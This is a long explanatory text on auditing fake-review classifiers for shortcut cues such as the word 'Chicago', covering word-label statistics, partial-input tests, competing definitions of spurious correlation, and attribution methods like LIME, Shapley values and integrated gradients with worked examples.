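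However, z also grows with the size of the collection. With four times as many reviews and the same proportions, the z for "Chicago" doubles to about 15 while the other measures stay the same. In a collection of a million reviews, almost any small difference in habit produces a large z. So z is best for deciding whether a link is real, the odds ratio for judging how strong it is, and coverage for seeing how many fakes it could affect.

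Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance of a word, but it is safer to count a word only once per review, because five uses of "Chicago" by the same guest are not independent evidence. The formula also ignores the reviews that lack the word, and it relies on an approximation that is poor for rare words. Fisher's exact test is a better choice for the final decision because it uses all four cells of the table and works with small counts.

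### False alarms among thousands of words

A collection of 800 reviews contains thousands of different words. Testing whether a word is linked to the label gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none. If an auditor tests 5,000 words and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05, about 250 would pass by chance even if no word were linked to the label, and some of them would look meaningful to someone looking for an explanation.

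The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues divided 0.01 by the 28,000 words in SNLI, so a word needs a z of nearly 5 to pass. "Chicago" would pass easily, but "my" would not. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many weaker links that are real.

False-discovery control is more lenient. It limits the share of false alarms among the cues that pass, which suits a search for suspects. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, works as follows:

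1. Choose a tolerable share of false alarms, q, such as 5%.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no greater than (k / m) × q.
4. Keep the first k cues.

If an auditor tests 5,000 words using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate (q) of 5%, they can keep 100 words if the hundredth-smallest p-value is at most 0.001, and should expect no more than about five of them to be false alarms. A Bonferroni correction at the same level would require a p-value of at most 0.00001 for each word. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee is only approximate for words, because it assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, and words occur together in complicated ways.

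Neither correction adjusts the estimated strength of the link between a cue and the label. Words at the top of a long list usually have odds ratios that are too high, because they rank there partly through chance. The solution is to divide the data before the search, look for cues in one part, and measure those cues again in the other. Ravuru and Srivastava keep a cue only if it passes in both parts with an odds ratio above a set minimum. Each author's reviews should stay together in one part, because otherwise a prolific writer's favourite phrase will appear in both and wrongly seem to be confirmed.

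Qu and colleagues also looked for stable cues, but used model weights instead of counts. They trained ten models, each on a different nine-tenths of the Chicago reviews, and kept only the words that ranked among the 25 most predictive of their class in all ten. This left 14 words for fake reviews and 16 for genuine ones. This is a weaker test than checking the cues on a separate part of the data, because any two of the models share eight-ninths of their training data.

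One of the 16 words, "Priceline", predicted that a review was genuine, but it may indicate which website the review came from rather than whether it is honest. According to the description of the corpus, the booking site Priceline was one of the six sites that supplied the genuine negative reviews, while all the fakes came from Mechanical Turk. People who reviewed a hotel on Priceline had probably booked it there and had reason to say so. When Qu and colleagues asked language models to explain the word, the resulting explanation was that real guests often mention prices and booking platforms. Repeating the test on more subsets of the same collection would not reveal a link to the source, because the word would pass each time.

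### Training on part of the input

Counting finds single cues, but a shortcut can also consist of many weak cues that together identify a class. A partial-input test checks for these by training a simple model on part of the data that should not be enough to decide the label. If the model still predicts the label well, that part contains cues that reveal it.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) made the method widely known. SNLI's designers gave crowd workers a photo caption, called the premise, and asked for three new sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true, and one definitely false. A classifier is supposed to compare the premise with a hypothesis, but Gururangan and colleagues hid the premise and trained a basic text classifier, which used only words and word pairs, on the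 hypothesis alone. They did the same with MultiNLI, a similar collection that covers more kinds of writing.

| Test set | Always guessing the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Nobody can know whether a sentence contradicts a caption without seeing the caption, so the scores must come from the way the workers wrote. Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words by PMI, after adding 100 to every count to keep rare words off the top of the list. Workers who needed a false sentence often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or punctuation marks) were neutral.

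Some of these habits probably came from the instructions. SNLI workers saw an example in which the true sentence described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of that label. Ott and colleagues' task may have had a similar effect, because it showed workers the hotel's name and website just before they started writing. That would explain "Chicago" at least as well as an instinct for advertising would.

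Gururangan and colleagues then tested full models that were given both sentences. The best one scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly and 72.7% on the others. This gap would be expected if the full model relied on the same giveaways, but the other pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

For reviews, the parts to test come from the list of cues that must not matter:

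- A punctuation-only model sees the marks in each review and none of the words.
- A length-only model sees the number of words and sentences.
- A metadata-only model sees facts such as the age of the account and whether it has a photo.

The auditor compares each model's score with the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% when half the reviews are fake. On a site where only 10% are fake, a model that calls every review genuine is right 90% of the time, so it is simpler to balance the classes first. A model that guesses on 800 balanced reviews will usually score between about 46.5% and 53.5%. A score of 53% could therefore easily be due to chance, but 60% is a clear warning.

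The part-of-speech model of Ott and colleagues is in effect a test of this kind, and its accuracy of 73.0% is 23 points above chance. Possessive pronouns such as "my" had the largest weight towards "fake". Punctuation is worth testing separately on these reviews, because Ott and colleagues' model based on psychological word categories associated exclamation marks and commas with fakes, and dashes and full stops with genuine reviews. They also matched the lengths of the fake and genuine reviews, so a model that uses only length should score close to 50%. Running one would confirm that the matching worked.

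The method is less conclusive for reviews than for sentence pairs. In a sentence pair, the hypothesis alone can't logically determine the label, so any score above chance reveals a flaw in the data. But honest and dishonest reviewers might really punctuate a little differently, and a punctuation-only score of 60% could reflect that, a difference between websites, or both. The score measures how much a model could gain from the cue, and the auditor has to check the collection records to find out why. A score near 50% doesn't rule the cue out, because punctuation might predict the label only in combination with something else, such as review length.

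When a partial-input model does well, the next step is to find out which cues it used. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, using a second model that learned to predict, from single words and negations, which hypotheses would make the hypothesis-only model more than 70% confident. The second model was right over 78% of the time on new examples. The hypothesis-only model's top words for contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

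Machine-written datasets have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the test on sentence pairs with hypotheses written by language models, and the partial models again did much better than guessing. Those trained on one language model's sentences also worked much better on other language models' sentences than on human ones. Language models apparently share some writing patterns, which could help explain why Schäfer and colleagues' detector recognised fake reviews by models whose output was not in its training data.

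### Which correlations are spurious

A search like this can produce a list of hundreds of cues. Researchers disagree about how many of them to call spurious.

Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing", which usually signals praise in film reviews. It can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader does not judge by the word alone. They therefore use the term "competency problem" for an ideal dataset in which no single feature changes the probability of the label.

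They also model how real data come to depart from this ideal. Imagine that a collector draws examples from an ideal dataset and, whenever a word appears with the "wrong" label, throws the example away with probability r. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the other label is

p = 1 / (2 − r)

With no rejection, p is 0.5. The invented "Chicago" counts give a precision of 0.706, which corresponds to an r of about 0.58, as if someone had taken 240 fake and 240 genuine reviews naming the city and discarded 140 of the genuine ones. Collecting more data the same way would only make this bias easier to detect.

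Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this definition treats very different correlations alike. If the reviewers in a collection like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. We can easily imagine other reviewers who dislike pizza, but not ones who use "amazing" to mean "bad". Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" also keeps the opinion positive, whereas changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. Eisenstein would call only cues like "pizza" spurious, because they correlate with the label but can be changed without changing the label.

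He uses a small artificial grammar to show that the two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a collection contains "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often. No single word then predicts the opinion, so the collection meets Gardner and colleagues' standard, yet changing any one of these words reverses the opinion. Real text would almost never be so perfectly balanced, so nearly every word will correlate with the label, and only knowledge of the subject can identify which correlations are likely to fail elsewhere.

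Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for classifying film reviews accurately, but they object to it as a test of whether a machine understands language. A website that wants to stop fraud needs accurate classification. Their definition would require it to distrust every intended cue on its list, so Eisenstein's definition is the better guide.

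His definition needs adjusting for fake reviews. Editing a film review can change the opinion it expresses, but no edit can make a fake review honest, because the label depends on what the writer did. His definition would therefore make every word spurious. Eisenstein notes that when the label causes the text, one asks instead whether the text would change if the label did. For "Chicago", that means asking whether the same person would name the city more often when lying than when telling the truth. Counts from two different websites can't answer this kind of question, but Soldner and colleagues' experiment can for smartphone reviews, because they assigned owners at random to lie or be honest.

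Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to divide suspect cues further. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the cue from an example would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would produce the label tied to the cue. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so it is irrelevant and a model should ignore it. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it but must not decide by it alone.

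Fake reviews also have necessary cues, if we define these as details that would change a careful moderator's verdict if altered, rather than details that would change whether the writer was honest. For example, if an account reports staying in Chicago and Miami on the same night, the dates expose the contradiction, though neither date proves anything by itself. A model that ignored dates would miss this. So would a search that counts one cue at a time, because no single date has to be more common among fakes.

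This distinction also affects how to test a model later. For an irrelevant cue, the tester can change the cue and see whether the decision stays the same. For a necessary one, the tester has to keep the cue and change the text around it, which can make the text harder for the model in other ways. Joshi and colleagues used two sets of sentence pairs to test whether a model relied too heavily on words shared between the sentences. On pairs that shared many words but whose second sentence did not follow from the first, the same model scored 56.2% in one set and 93.6% in the other. The lower-scoring set also required an understanding of grammar that was rare in the training data.

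### Cues that a model may or may not use

All these methods describe the data, so they can nominate cues for investigation but can't establish that a particular model uses any of them.

There is some evidence that models tend to pick up the cues with high z-statistics. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as its entire input. The 50 words with the highest z for a label raised the model's probability for that label by between 8 and 15 percentage points more, on average, than the 50 with the lowest. Gardner and colleagues caution that a single word is a very unnatural input and that the model might treat the same words differently in a sentence.

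You can also learn little about any one word from an average over 50. Ravuru and Srivastava provide the strongest counterexample. In their sentence pairs, the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10.01 for contradiction, more than twice that of the invented "Chicago" example. But when they edited the pattern out, neither of their two models changed its predictions enough to count as using it.

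Such a result may occur because cues overlap. A fake review that mentions "the James Chicago Hotel" contains both "Chicago" and "hotel", which are among the strongest signs of a fake in Ott and colleagues' model. Another model trained on the same reviews might rely mostly on "hotel" and give "Chicago" hardly any weight, even though each word's count in those reviews would be unchanged.

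## Listing the words and signals that drive the model's decisions

The auditor has to inspect the model itself to see what it learned, because counts from the training data show only what it could have learned. This is easiest with a linear model, because the weights fully determine how it scores a review.

Ott and colleagues published the 15 features that weighed most towards each class in their best model, in order but without the weights. "Chicago" is first on the list for fake reviews, followed by "my" and "hotel", and "luxury", "Hilton" and "husband" appear further down. The list for genuine reviews starts with the dash and includes "location", "floor", "bathroom" and both parentheses.

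An auditor can compare these features with the list of accepted and excluded cues that the designers wrote beforehand. The table sorts 23 of the 30 features this way. This sorting is an interpretation, not a result from the study, and another team could justify a different one.

| Group | Towards "fake" | Towards "genuine" | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, if the designers accept concrete detail as a cue | None | "location", "floor", "bathroom", "small" | People who were never there find a place's layout hard to invent |
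| Doubtful | "luxury", "experience", "spa", "business", "vacation", "husband", "my husband" | "helpful", the dollar sign | They may come from invention, from the hotel's website or from the kind of guest |
| Suspect | "Chicago", "Hilton", "hotel", "my", "I", a comma followed by "and" | Dash, parentheses, total punctuation | Names, pronouns and punctuation must not matter |

No feature in the first row counts towards fraud. The features in the table that a designer could readily accept are all evidence of honesty. A guest who writes two cheerful sentences without mentioning a floor or a bathroom therefore has little to offset "my" and "Chicago", which count towards fraud.

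Ott and colleagues explain the doubtful words "husband", "business" and "vacation" as signs that the writer is focusing on things outside the hotel, which would make sense for someone who has never been inside it. But people who travel with their husbands also use "husband" in honest reviews, and the word makes the model more likely to label those reviews fake too.

Their weaker models offer a partial check on such explanations. The model that used only psychological categories associated words about space with genuine reviews, as the theory of invented detail predicts. But it associated words about seeing, feeling and perception in general with fakes, which fits the theory badly. It also associated negative emotion with genuine reviews, probably because the paid writers had instructions to praise the hotel. That cue could easily fail on fakes written to damage a competitor.

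The part-of-speech model has a similar oddity. Informative writing usually contains more nouns, so nouns should have counted towards "genuine", but singular proper nouns had a weight of 0.041 towards "fake". "Chicago" and "Hilton" are singular proper nouns, so the city name may have influenced even a model that was not given any words.

### How weights can mislead

A weight is the effect of one unit of a feature, so its size depends on the unit. Suppose a model has a weight of 0.4 per star of rating and 0.002 per day of account age. Account age can still affect the log-odds more than rating does, because a thousand-day difference in age changes them by 2.0, while the largest possible difference in rating, four stars, changes them by only 1.6. The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation before ranking.

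Text has a less obvious version of this problem. Ott and colleagues scaled the word counts in each review so that their squares add up to one, which keeps long reviews from dominating. If a review contains 100 different words and word pairs, each appearing once, each gets a value of 1/√100, or 0.1. If it contains 25, each gets 0.2. A single "Chicago" therefore counts twice as much in the shorter review.

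Correlated features also make individual weights hard to interpret. "My", "husband" and "my husband" are all among the 15 strongest signs of a fake, and a review that contains the phrase triggers all three. Suppose two features always occur together and add a total of 0.6 to the log-odds. The training data cannot determine whether the weights should be 0.6 and 0, or 0.3 and 0.3, because both versions give every review the same score.

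The choice then depends on the training method. Many methods penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours an even split, because 0.3² + 0.3² is 0.18 while 0.6² is 0.36. A penalty on absolute values is 0.6 either way, but in practice it often leads to a model that keeps one feature and drops the other. An auditor who found that "husband" had a weight of zero in the second model might wrongly conclude that the phrase had no effect.

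Splitting a cue across many features can also hide it entirely. If a model has learned to recognise the city from "Chicago", "downtown Chicago", "Michigan Avenue" and 20 similar phrases, each may have a weight too small to appear in the top 15. The weights of related features can also cancel. In Ott and colleagues' model, "hotel" is a strong sign of a fake review but "the hotel" is a strong sign of a genuine one, and a review containing "the hotel" gets both weights. It is safer to group related features and add up their contributions in each review before deciding whether the group matters.

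### Attribution when nobody can read the weights

A fine-tuned language model has millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a single word such as "Chicago", so a table of weights doesn't show which words drive its decisions. Auditors instead use attribution, which gives each word or other input a share of the credit for one decision.

An invented linear model shows what attribution has to do, since its correct answer is known. The review is "My husband photographed Chicago from the bathroom window." The model has a bias of −0.2 and weights of +0.9 for "Chicago", +0.4 for "my", +0.5 for "husband" and −0.7 for "bathroom". All other words have a weight of zero. The log-odds are

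z = −0.2 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.9

which gives a fraud score of 0.71. Without "Chicago" z is 0 and the score is 0.50, so the name accounts for 0.21 of the score, or 0.9 in log-odds.

Deleting one word at a time works here because the model adds up each word's contribution separately. It can fail when words interact. Suppose another model adds 0.6 to a review's score if it contains "Chicago" or "Hilton", and no more if it contains both. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so the auditor would conclude that neither matters. Attribution methods avoid this problem by changing many words together.

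### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, to work with any classifier that can return a score. It imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one review with a linear model small enough to read. For text, it works as follows:

1. List the distinct words in the review.
2. Make several thousand copies. In each, delete a random number of randomly chosen words, removing every occurrence of a chosen word.
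3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Pick the K words that best predict the scores, and fit a linear model that uses only those words.

The coefficients of the small model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. L measures how badly g imitates f:

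L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

The sum runs over the altered copies. Here z is a copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words it kept, and πₓ(z) is its closeness to the original review x:

πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

D is a distance, usually the cosine distance for text, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls as words are removed. For a review of ten distinct words and a σ of 0.25, a copy that keeps eight words has a closeness of 0.84, and one that keeps two has a closeness below 0.01, so the explanation depends almost entirely on copies that lose few words. With a σ of 1, the values are 0.99 and 0.74, so copies with hardly any text left influence the explanation nearly as much as the rest.

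Four words matter in the review about the bathroom window, so there are 16 ways to keep or delete them. If LIME used each combination once, weighted them equally, and was fitted to probabilities, it would give "Chicago" a coefficient of +0.21. If it was fitted to log-odds instead, the coefficient would be +0.9, which is the word's true weight.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models when they already knew which words each model used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, and LIME recovered over 90% of the words used. Another method, which removed words one at a time, did much worse on the trees because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

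LIME can only attribute a decision to the parts of the input that it deletes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia pictures "retro", which no patch of the picture can explain. A classifier that flags short reviews poses the same problem, because an explanation that lists words can't show the effect of length. An auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on length or punctuation has to make that feature a separate component of the explanation or test for it another way.

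### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In attribution the members are the words, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the review and its output when every word is missing. The Shapley value of word j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out j. There are n words in total, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The factorial term is the probability that exactly the words in S come before j when the words are added in random order. The formula therefore averages the change in output from adding j over all possible orders.

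For the model that adds 0.6 for "Chicago" or "Hilton", whichever word is added first raises the output by 0.6, and the second doesn't change it. Each word comes first in half the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.3. Shapley values add up exactly to the change in output that they explain. *From prediction to explanation* (2024), which applies both LIME and Shapley values to influential negative reviews, describes this adding-up as the principle behind SHAP, a widely used program for computing Shapley values.

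Calculating the values exactly soon becomes impossible as reviews get longer. A review of only 20 words has 1,048,576 subsets of words, and the fake reviews in Ott and colleagues' collection averaged 116 words. For most models, SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of these subsets. For boosted trees, a version called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to calculate exact values quickly.

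The formula does not specify what a missing word is. One answer is that the word is absent. Another is that its value comes from a review chosen at random, so that the comparison is with an average review. For a linear model the second choice gives

φⱼ = wⱼ · ( xⱼ − average of xⱼ )

"Chicago" occurs in 42.5% of reviews in the invented counts used earlier, so its Shapley value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.425), or about 0.52. The table compares the two choices. Its 70% share for "my" comes from the same counts, and the shares for the other words are also invented.

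| Word | Weight | Share of reviews with the word | Compared with an empty review | Compared with an average review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | +0.9 | 42.5% | +0.90 | +0.52 |
| my | +0.4 | 70% | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| husband | +0.5 | 10% | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| bathroom | −0.7 | 20% | −0.70 | −0.56 |
| Starting value | | | −0.20 | +0.37 |
| Total | | | +0.90 | +0.90 |

Both columns describe the same model and the same review correctly, but "Chicago" has the largest effect in one and "bathroom" in the other. "My" has almost no effect in the second column because most reviews contain it. The comparison with an average review also assigns scores to absent words. A review that does not name the city gets −0.38 for "Chicago", which may surprise an auditor who expects to see only words from the text.

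### Integrated gradients

LIME and SHAP can work without access to a model's internals. An auditor who has access to the inside of a neural network can use its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. A plain gradient is unreliable when the score is already close to 0 or 1. In the invented linear model, "Chicago" has the same weight of 0.9 in every review, but its slope in probability is 0.185 for a review scored 0.71 and only 0.016 (0.9 × 0.982 × 0.018) for a review scored 0.982.

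Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published a remedy in 2017 called integrated gradients. It starts from a neutral input, the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the real one, adding up the gradients along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂F( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂xⱼ ] dα

F is the output, x the review, x′ the baseline, and α the fraction of the way from x′ to x. A computer approximates the integral with an average over perhaps 50 or 300 steps. The exact attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so if the computed sum misses that difference by more than a few percent, the auditor should use more steps.

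With an empty review as the baseline, "Chicago" contributes 0.9 to the worked review's log-odds, because a linear model's slope is constant. In probability, the score rises from 0.45 for the empty review to 0.71, and "Chicago" accounts for 0.21 of that 0.26 increase.

A network turns each word into a list of several hundred numbers. Integrated gradients gives each number an attribution, and the auditor adds these up for each word. The network may also split "Lakeview" into "Lake" and "view", in which case the auditor adds up the totals for the pieces too. The baseline is usually all zeros or the filler that pads short texts. Points halfway between filler and "Chicago" correspond to no real word, so the method relies partly on how the network behaves on inputs it will never receive.

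### Settings that change the answer

Changing only the baseline can change which word ranks first, so an attribution means little without a record of its settings. The record should include the baseline, the output explained (probability or log-odds), the number of samples or steps, and, for LIME, how it weights samples by their closeness to the original review and the maximum number of words in the explanation.

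Random sampling adds noise. If the effect of "Chicago" varies between word orders with a standard deviation of 0.3, an estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.03, and halving that error takes 400 orders. The auditor can check this by running the explanation several times with different random seeds. If the top words change, the sample is too small.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists random sampling as a source of instability in LIME, and lists as a drawback that the user must choose the number of features. If a shortcut is spread over many phrases, an explanation limited to six words will omit most of them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in a comparison on synthetic data, but the task did not involve text.

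The choice between integrated gradients and LIME may depend on how much access the auditor has to the model. Integrated gradients requires access to the network itself. LIME can work with yes-or-no answers as well as scores, so an auditor can apply it to a commercial model that replies only "fraud" or "normal". Because each of these answers carries less information than a score, the auditor will probably need more samples and have to pay more.

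### From one explanation to a choice between models

Explaining a single decision can show that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to one post from a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The words that counted most included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with religion. A count showed that "Posting" was common in the training posts but appeared almost only in those about atheism. Deleting the message headers would not have solved the problem, because the classifier also used the names of people who posted often.

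O'Reilly's *Introduction to local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME)* describes the same discovery with another model, a random forest of 500 trees that scored 92.4%. It also reports that "Posting" occurred in almost 20% of the test posts, and that only two of the posts containing it in each set, training and test, were about Christianity. Because the test data shared this pattern, held-out accuracy gave no warning. The University of Washington's *LIME* page notes that the forest behaved roughly like a linear model of six words near the post being explained, although it was more complicated elsewhere.

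Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people with no training in machine learning could use such explanations to choose between the original classifier and the version trained without many of the irrelevant words. The second version had done worse on held-out posts but better on new web pages. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with six words in each explanation, and picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.

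The experiment had four versions, each with 100 participants. Explanations came from either LIME or the method that removes words one at a time, and posts were chosen either at random or for variety. Participants were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions. They did better with LIME than with the word-removal method, and choosing posts for variety helped a great deal.

A simulation on book and DVD reviews is closer to the problem of the city name. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial cues to reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. In the training and validation data, each cue occurred in 10% of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, it occurred in 10% of both. They trained pairs of random forests until the two forests in a pair differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points in validation accuracy but by at least 5 in test accuracy.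 A simulated user then read a few explanations, distrusted any artificial cues in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those cues. Across 800 runs, LIME with varied examples identified the better forest more often than the other methods did.

Bad cues were easier to recognise in both experiments than they are in fraud moderation. Anyone can tell that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion, and the simulated user could identify every artificial cue. Few people know whether "luxury" or "my" is a sign of fraud, so whoever checks a review classifier has to compare its explanations with the designers' list and the records of how the data was produced.

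### Which decisions to read

Nobody can read an explanation for every review, and a handful picked at random will mostly repeat the common cues. The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues used to find varied examples is called submodular pick. It first explains a large number of reviews and gives each word j an importance

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

where Wᵢⱼ is the attribution of word j in review i. It then looks for a small set of reviews whose explanations together cover the greatest total importance, counting each word only once.

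Suppose "Chicago" has an importance of 3, "my" 2, and "luxury", "floor" and "bathroom" 1 each. The explanation of review A contains "Chicago" and "my", for a total of 5. Review B's contains "Chicago" and "luxury", for a total of 4, and review C's contains "floor" and "bathroom", for a total of 2. The procedure picks A first. It picks C next, because C adds 2 while B adds only 1 now that "Chicago" is covered. Finding the best possible set is too slow for large collections, but this step-by-step method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible coverage.

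To estimate how common a cue is, the auditor needs a random sample of the decisions in question, not reviews selected for variety. If a cue drives 3% of the flags, a random sample of 100 flagged reviews has a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

The sample should also cover the groups where a shortcut does harm, including honest reviews that the model flagged, confirmed fakes that it passed, reviews just above and below the threshold, and reviews by newcomers. Honest reviews with high fraud scores are probably the best place to start, because whatever raised the score was misleading in that case.

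### Pooling attributions over many reviews

The most common summary ranks words and signals by their mean absolute attribution, which is the average over all reviews with the signs ignored. Ignoring the signs prevents a word that counts towards fraud in some reviews and against it in others from averaging out to zero. It also removes the direction of each effect, so the auditor has to report that separately.

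Ranking cues by their average effect across all reviews favours common ones. A word that adds 0.1 to the log-odds in half of all reviews has a mean effect of 0.05. A word that adds 3 in one review out of a hundred ranks lower, with a mean of 0.03, although it can raise the predicted probability that a review is fake from 0.29 to 0.89. The pooled list should therefore show, for each cue, how many reviews contain it, its average effect in those reviews, and how many decisions would change without it.

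*Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) reports mean absolute SHAP values for a detector of machine-written academic peer reviews. The absence of personal signals in the text had the largest value in all three of its tree-based models, at 2.652 in XGBoost, 3.508 in LightGBM and 0.121 in the random forest. A difference in units would account for much of the forest's lower value, since XGBoost and LightGBM usually give SHAP values in log-odds and a random forest gives them in probability.

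The same study also includes beeswarm plots, which have one dot per review. The dot's position shows the attribution and its colour shows the feature's value, so readers can see unusual groups of reviews that an average would hide. XGBoost's built-in importance score attributed 57.8% of the total improvement across the trees to the absence of personal signals, but it does not show whether that absence made a review more or less likely to be classified as fake, or how much it affected any particular review.

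The signed attributions of related cues need to be summed within each review before they are averaged across reviews. Otherwise, the 20 phrases that identify Chicago will each rank low as separate entries.

### Attribution studies of fake-review detectors

Researchers have applied these methods to fake-review detectors several times since 2024, mostly to make decisions understandable to users. In *Do the Explanations Make Sense?*, Shajalal, Atabuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, DistilBERT and XLNet, and explained their decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes credit for the network's output back, layer by layer, to the input words.

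In one book review that the model called fake, the words that contributed most to that decision included "read", "chance", "enjoy", "liked", "loved" and "stars". Shajalal and colleagues took them as signs of exaggerated praise. But two early language models wrote all 20,000 fake reviews in one of their two datasets, on which DistilBERT reached 95.9% accuracy. A detector could have learned how those models use such words, which would produce the same highlighting.

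Twelve master's students then rated the authenticity of three reviews, all fake, before and after seeing the highlighted words. Of the 36 ratings, 24 stayed the same, five moved towards "fake" and seven moved towards "authentic". With so few students this may be chance, but there is no sign that the highlights helped. Several students objected that single words were the wrong unit to highlight, and that they had recognised the fakes by the structure of the whole text.

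Some of the same researchers later tested an alternative to highlighting. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews and instructed a language model to write explanations in those terms. When 166 participants compared these explanations with highlighted words, the written explanations had advantages in understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and decision support.

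For an audit, that result is closer to a warning, because a text that presents a decision in terms people already accept is designed to sound plausible. The study measured what people thought of the text, not whether it matched the classifier. Naveed and colleagues object that highlighted words tend to reflect correlations the model has learned rather than cues people find meaningful, but those correlations are what an auditor is looking for.

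People can also find an explanation useful when it has not helped them understand the model. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), participants tried to predict a detector's decisions. Their accuracy fell by 13.12% after they saw LIME explanations, yet they rated LIME as more useful than the two other methods.

The top cues are different for models that use behaviour. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) looked for Amazon products whose sellers buy fake reviews. Features of the network that connects products through shared reviewers predicted this better than text, images or other product data. When the researchers grouped products without using labels, two clusters with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of those that their random forest had identified as buyers. This shows that the forest's decisions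 follow the network closely. It is weaker evidence that the decisions are right, because the 70% is a share of the forest's own predictions, not of confirmed buyers.

In *Multimodal machine learning framework for fake review detection*, Rashmi, Shobha and colleagues (2026) combined text, behaviour, posting times and links between reviewers. Their XGBoost model was 94% accurate. The strongest features by SHAP value were the reviewer's degree centrality (a measure of how many connections they have), the number of other people who had reviewed the same businesses, account age, star rating and sentiment. The model was more likely to classify a review as fake if the reviewer had more connections.

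Having many connections could indicate a group of fraudsters who review the same businesses on request, but a model that relies on this signal could also flag honest enthusiasts. In a network that links users to the businesses they have reviewed, every review adds to a user's connections, and anyone who reviews a popular restaurant gains hundreds of co-reviewers. Kamerer found the opposite bias in Yelp's filter, which tended to hide reviews by people with few friends and few reviews.

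Rashmi and colleagues state that the explanations ensured their models had learned meaningful patterns and not noise or bias. SHAP values can't ensure this, because they would rank a shortcut just as high as a legitimate cue. They report no test for shortcuts, such as checking how often the model flags prolific reviewers known to be honest. Shajalal and colleagues, like Naveed and colleagues, instead study what users make of an explanation.

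Feature names also need checking. Rashmi and colleagues describe data with fields for the user, business, rating, text, date and label, but none for when an account opened. They estimated account age from public review data. A moderator who saw "account age" near the top of an explanation would probably assume it was measured from the registration date.

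## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected

An auditor can use attribution to confirm a suspected shortcut or to find one nobody suspected. To confirm that a classifier relies on the city name, the auditor runs attribution on some flagged reviews that contain "Chicago" and checks how much the word contributed. Finding an unsuspected shortcut is harder because the auditor has no particular cue to check and must notice something wrong while reading explanations of ordinary decisions.

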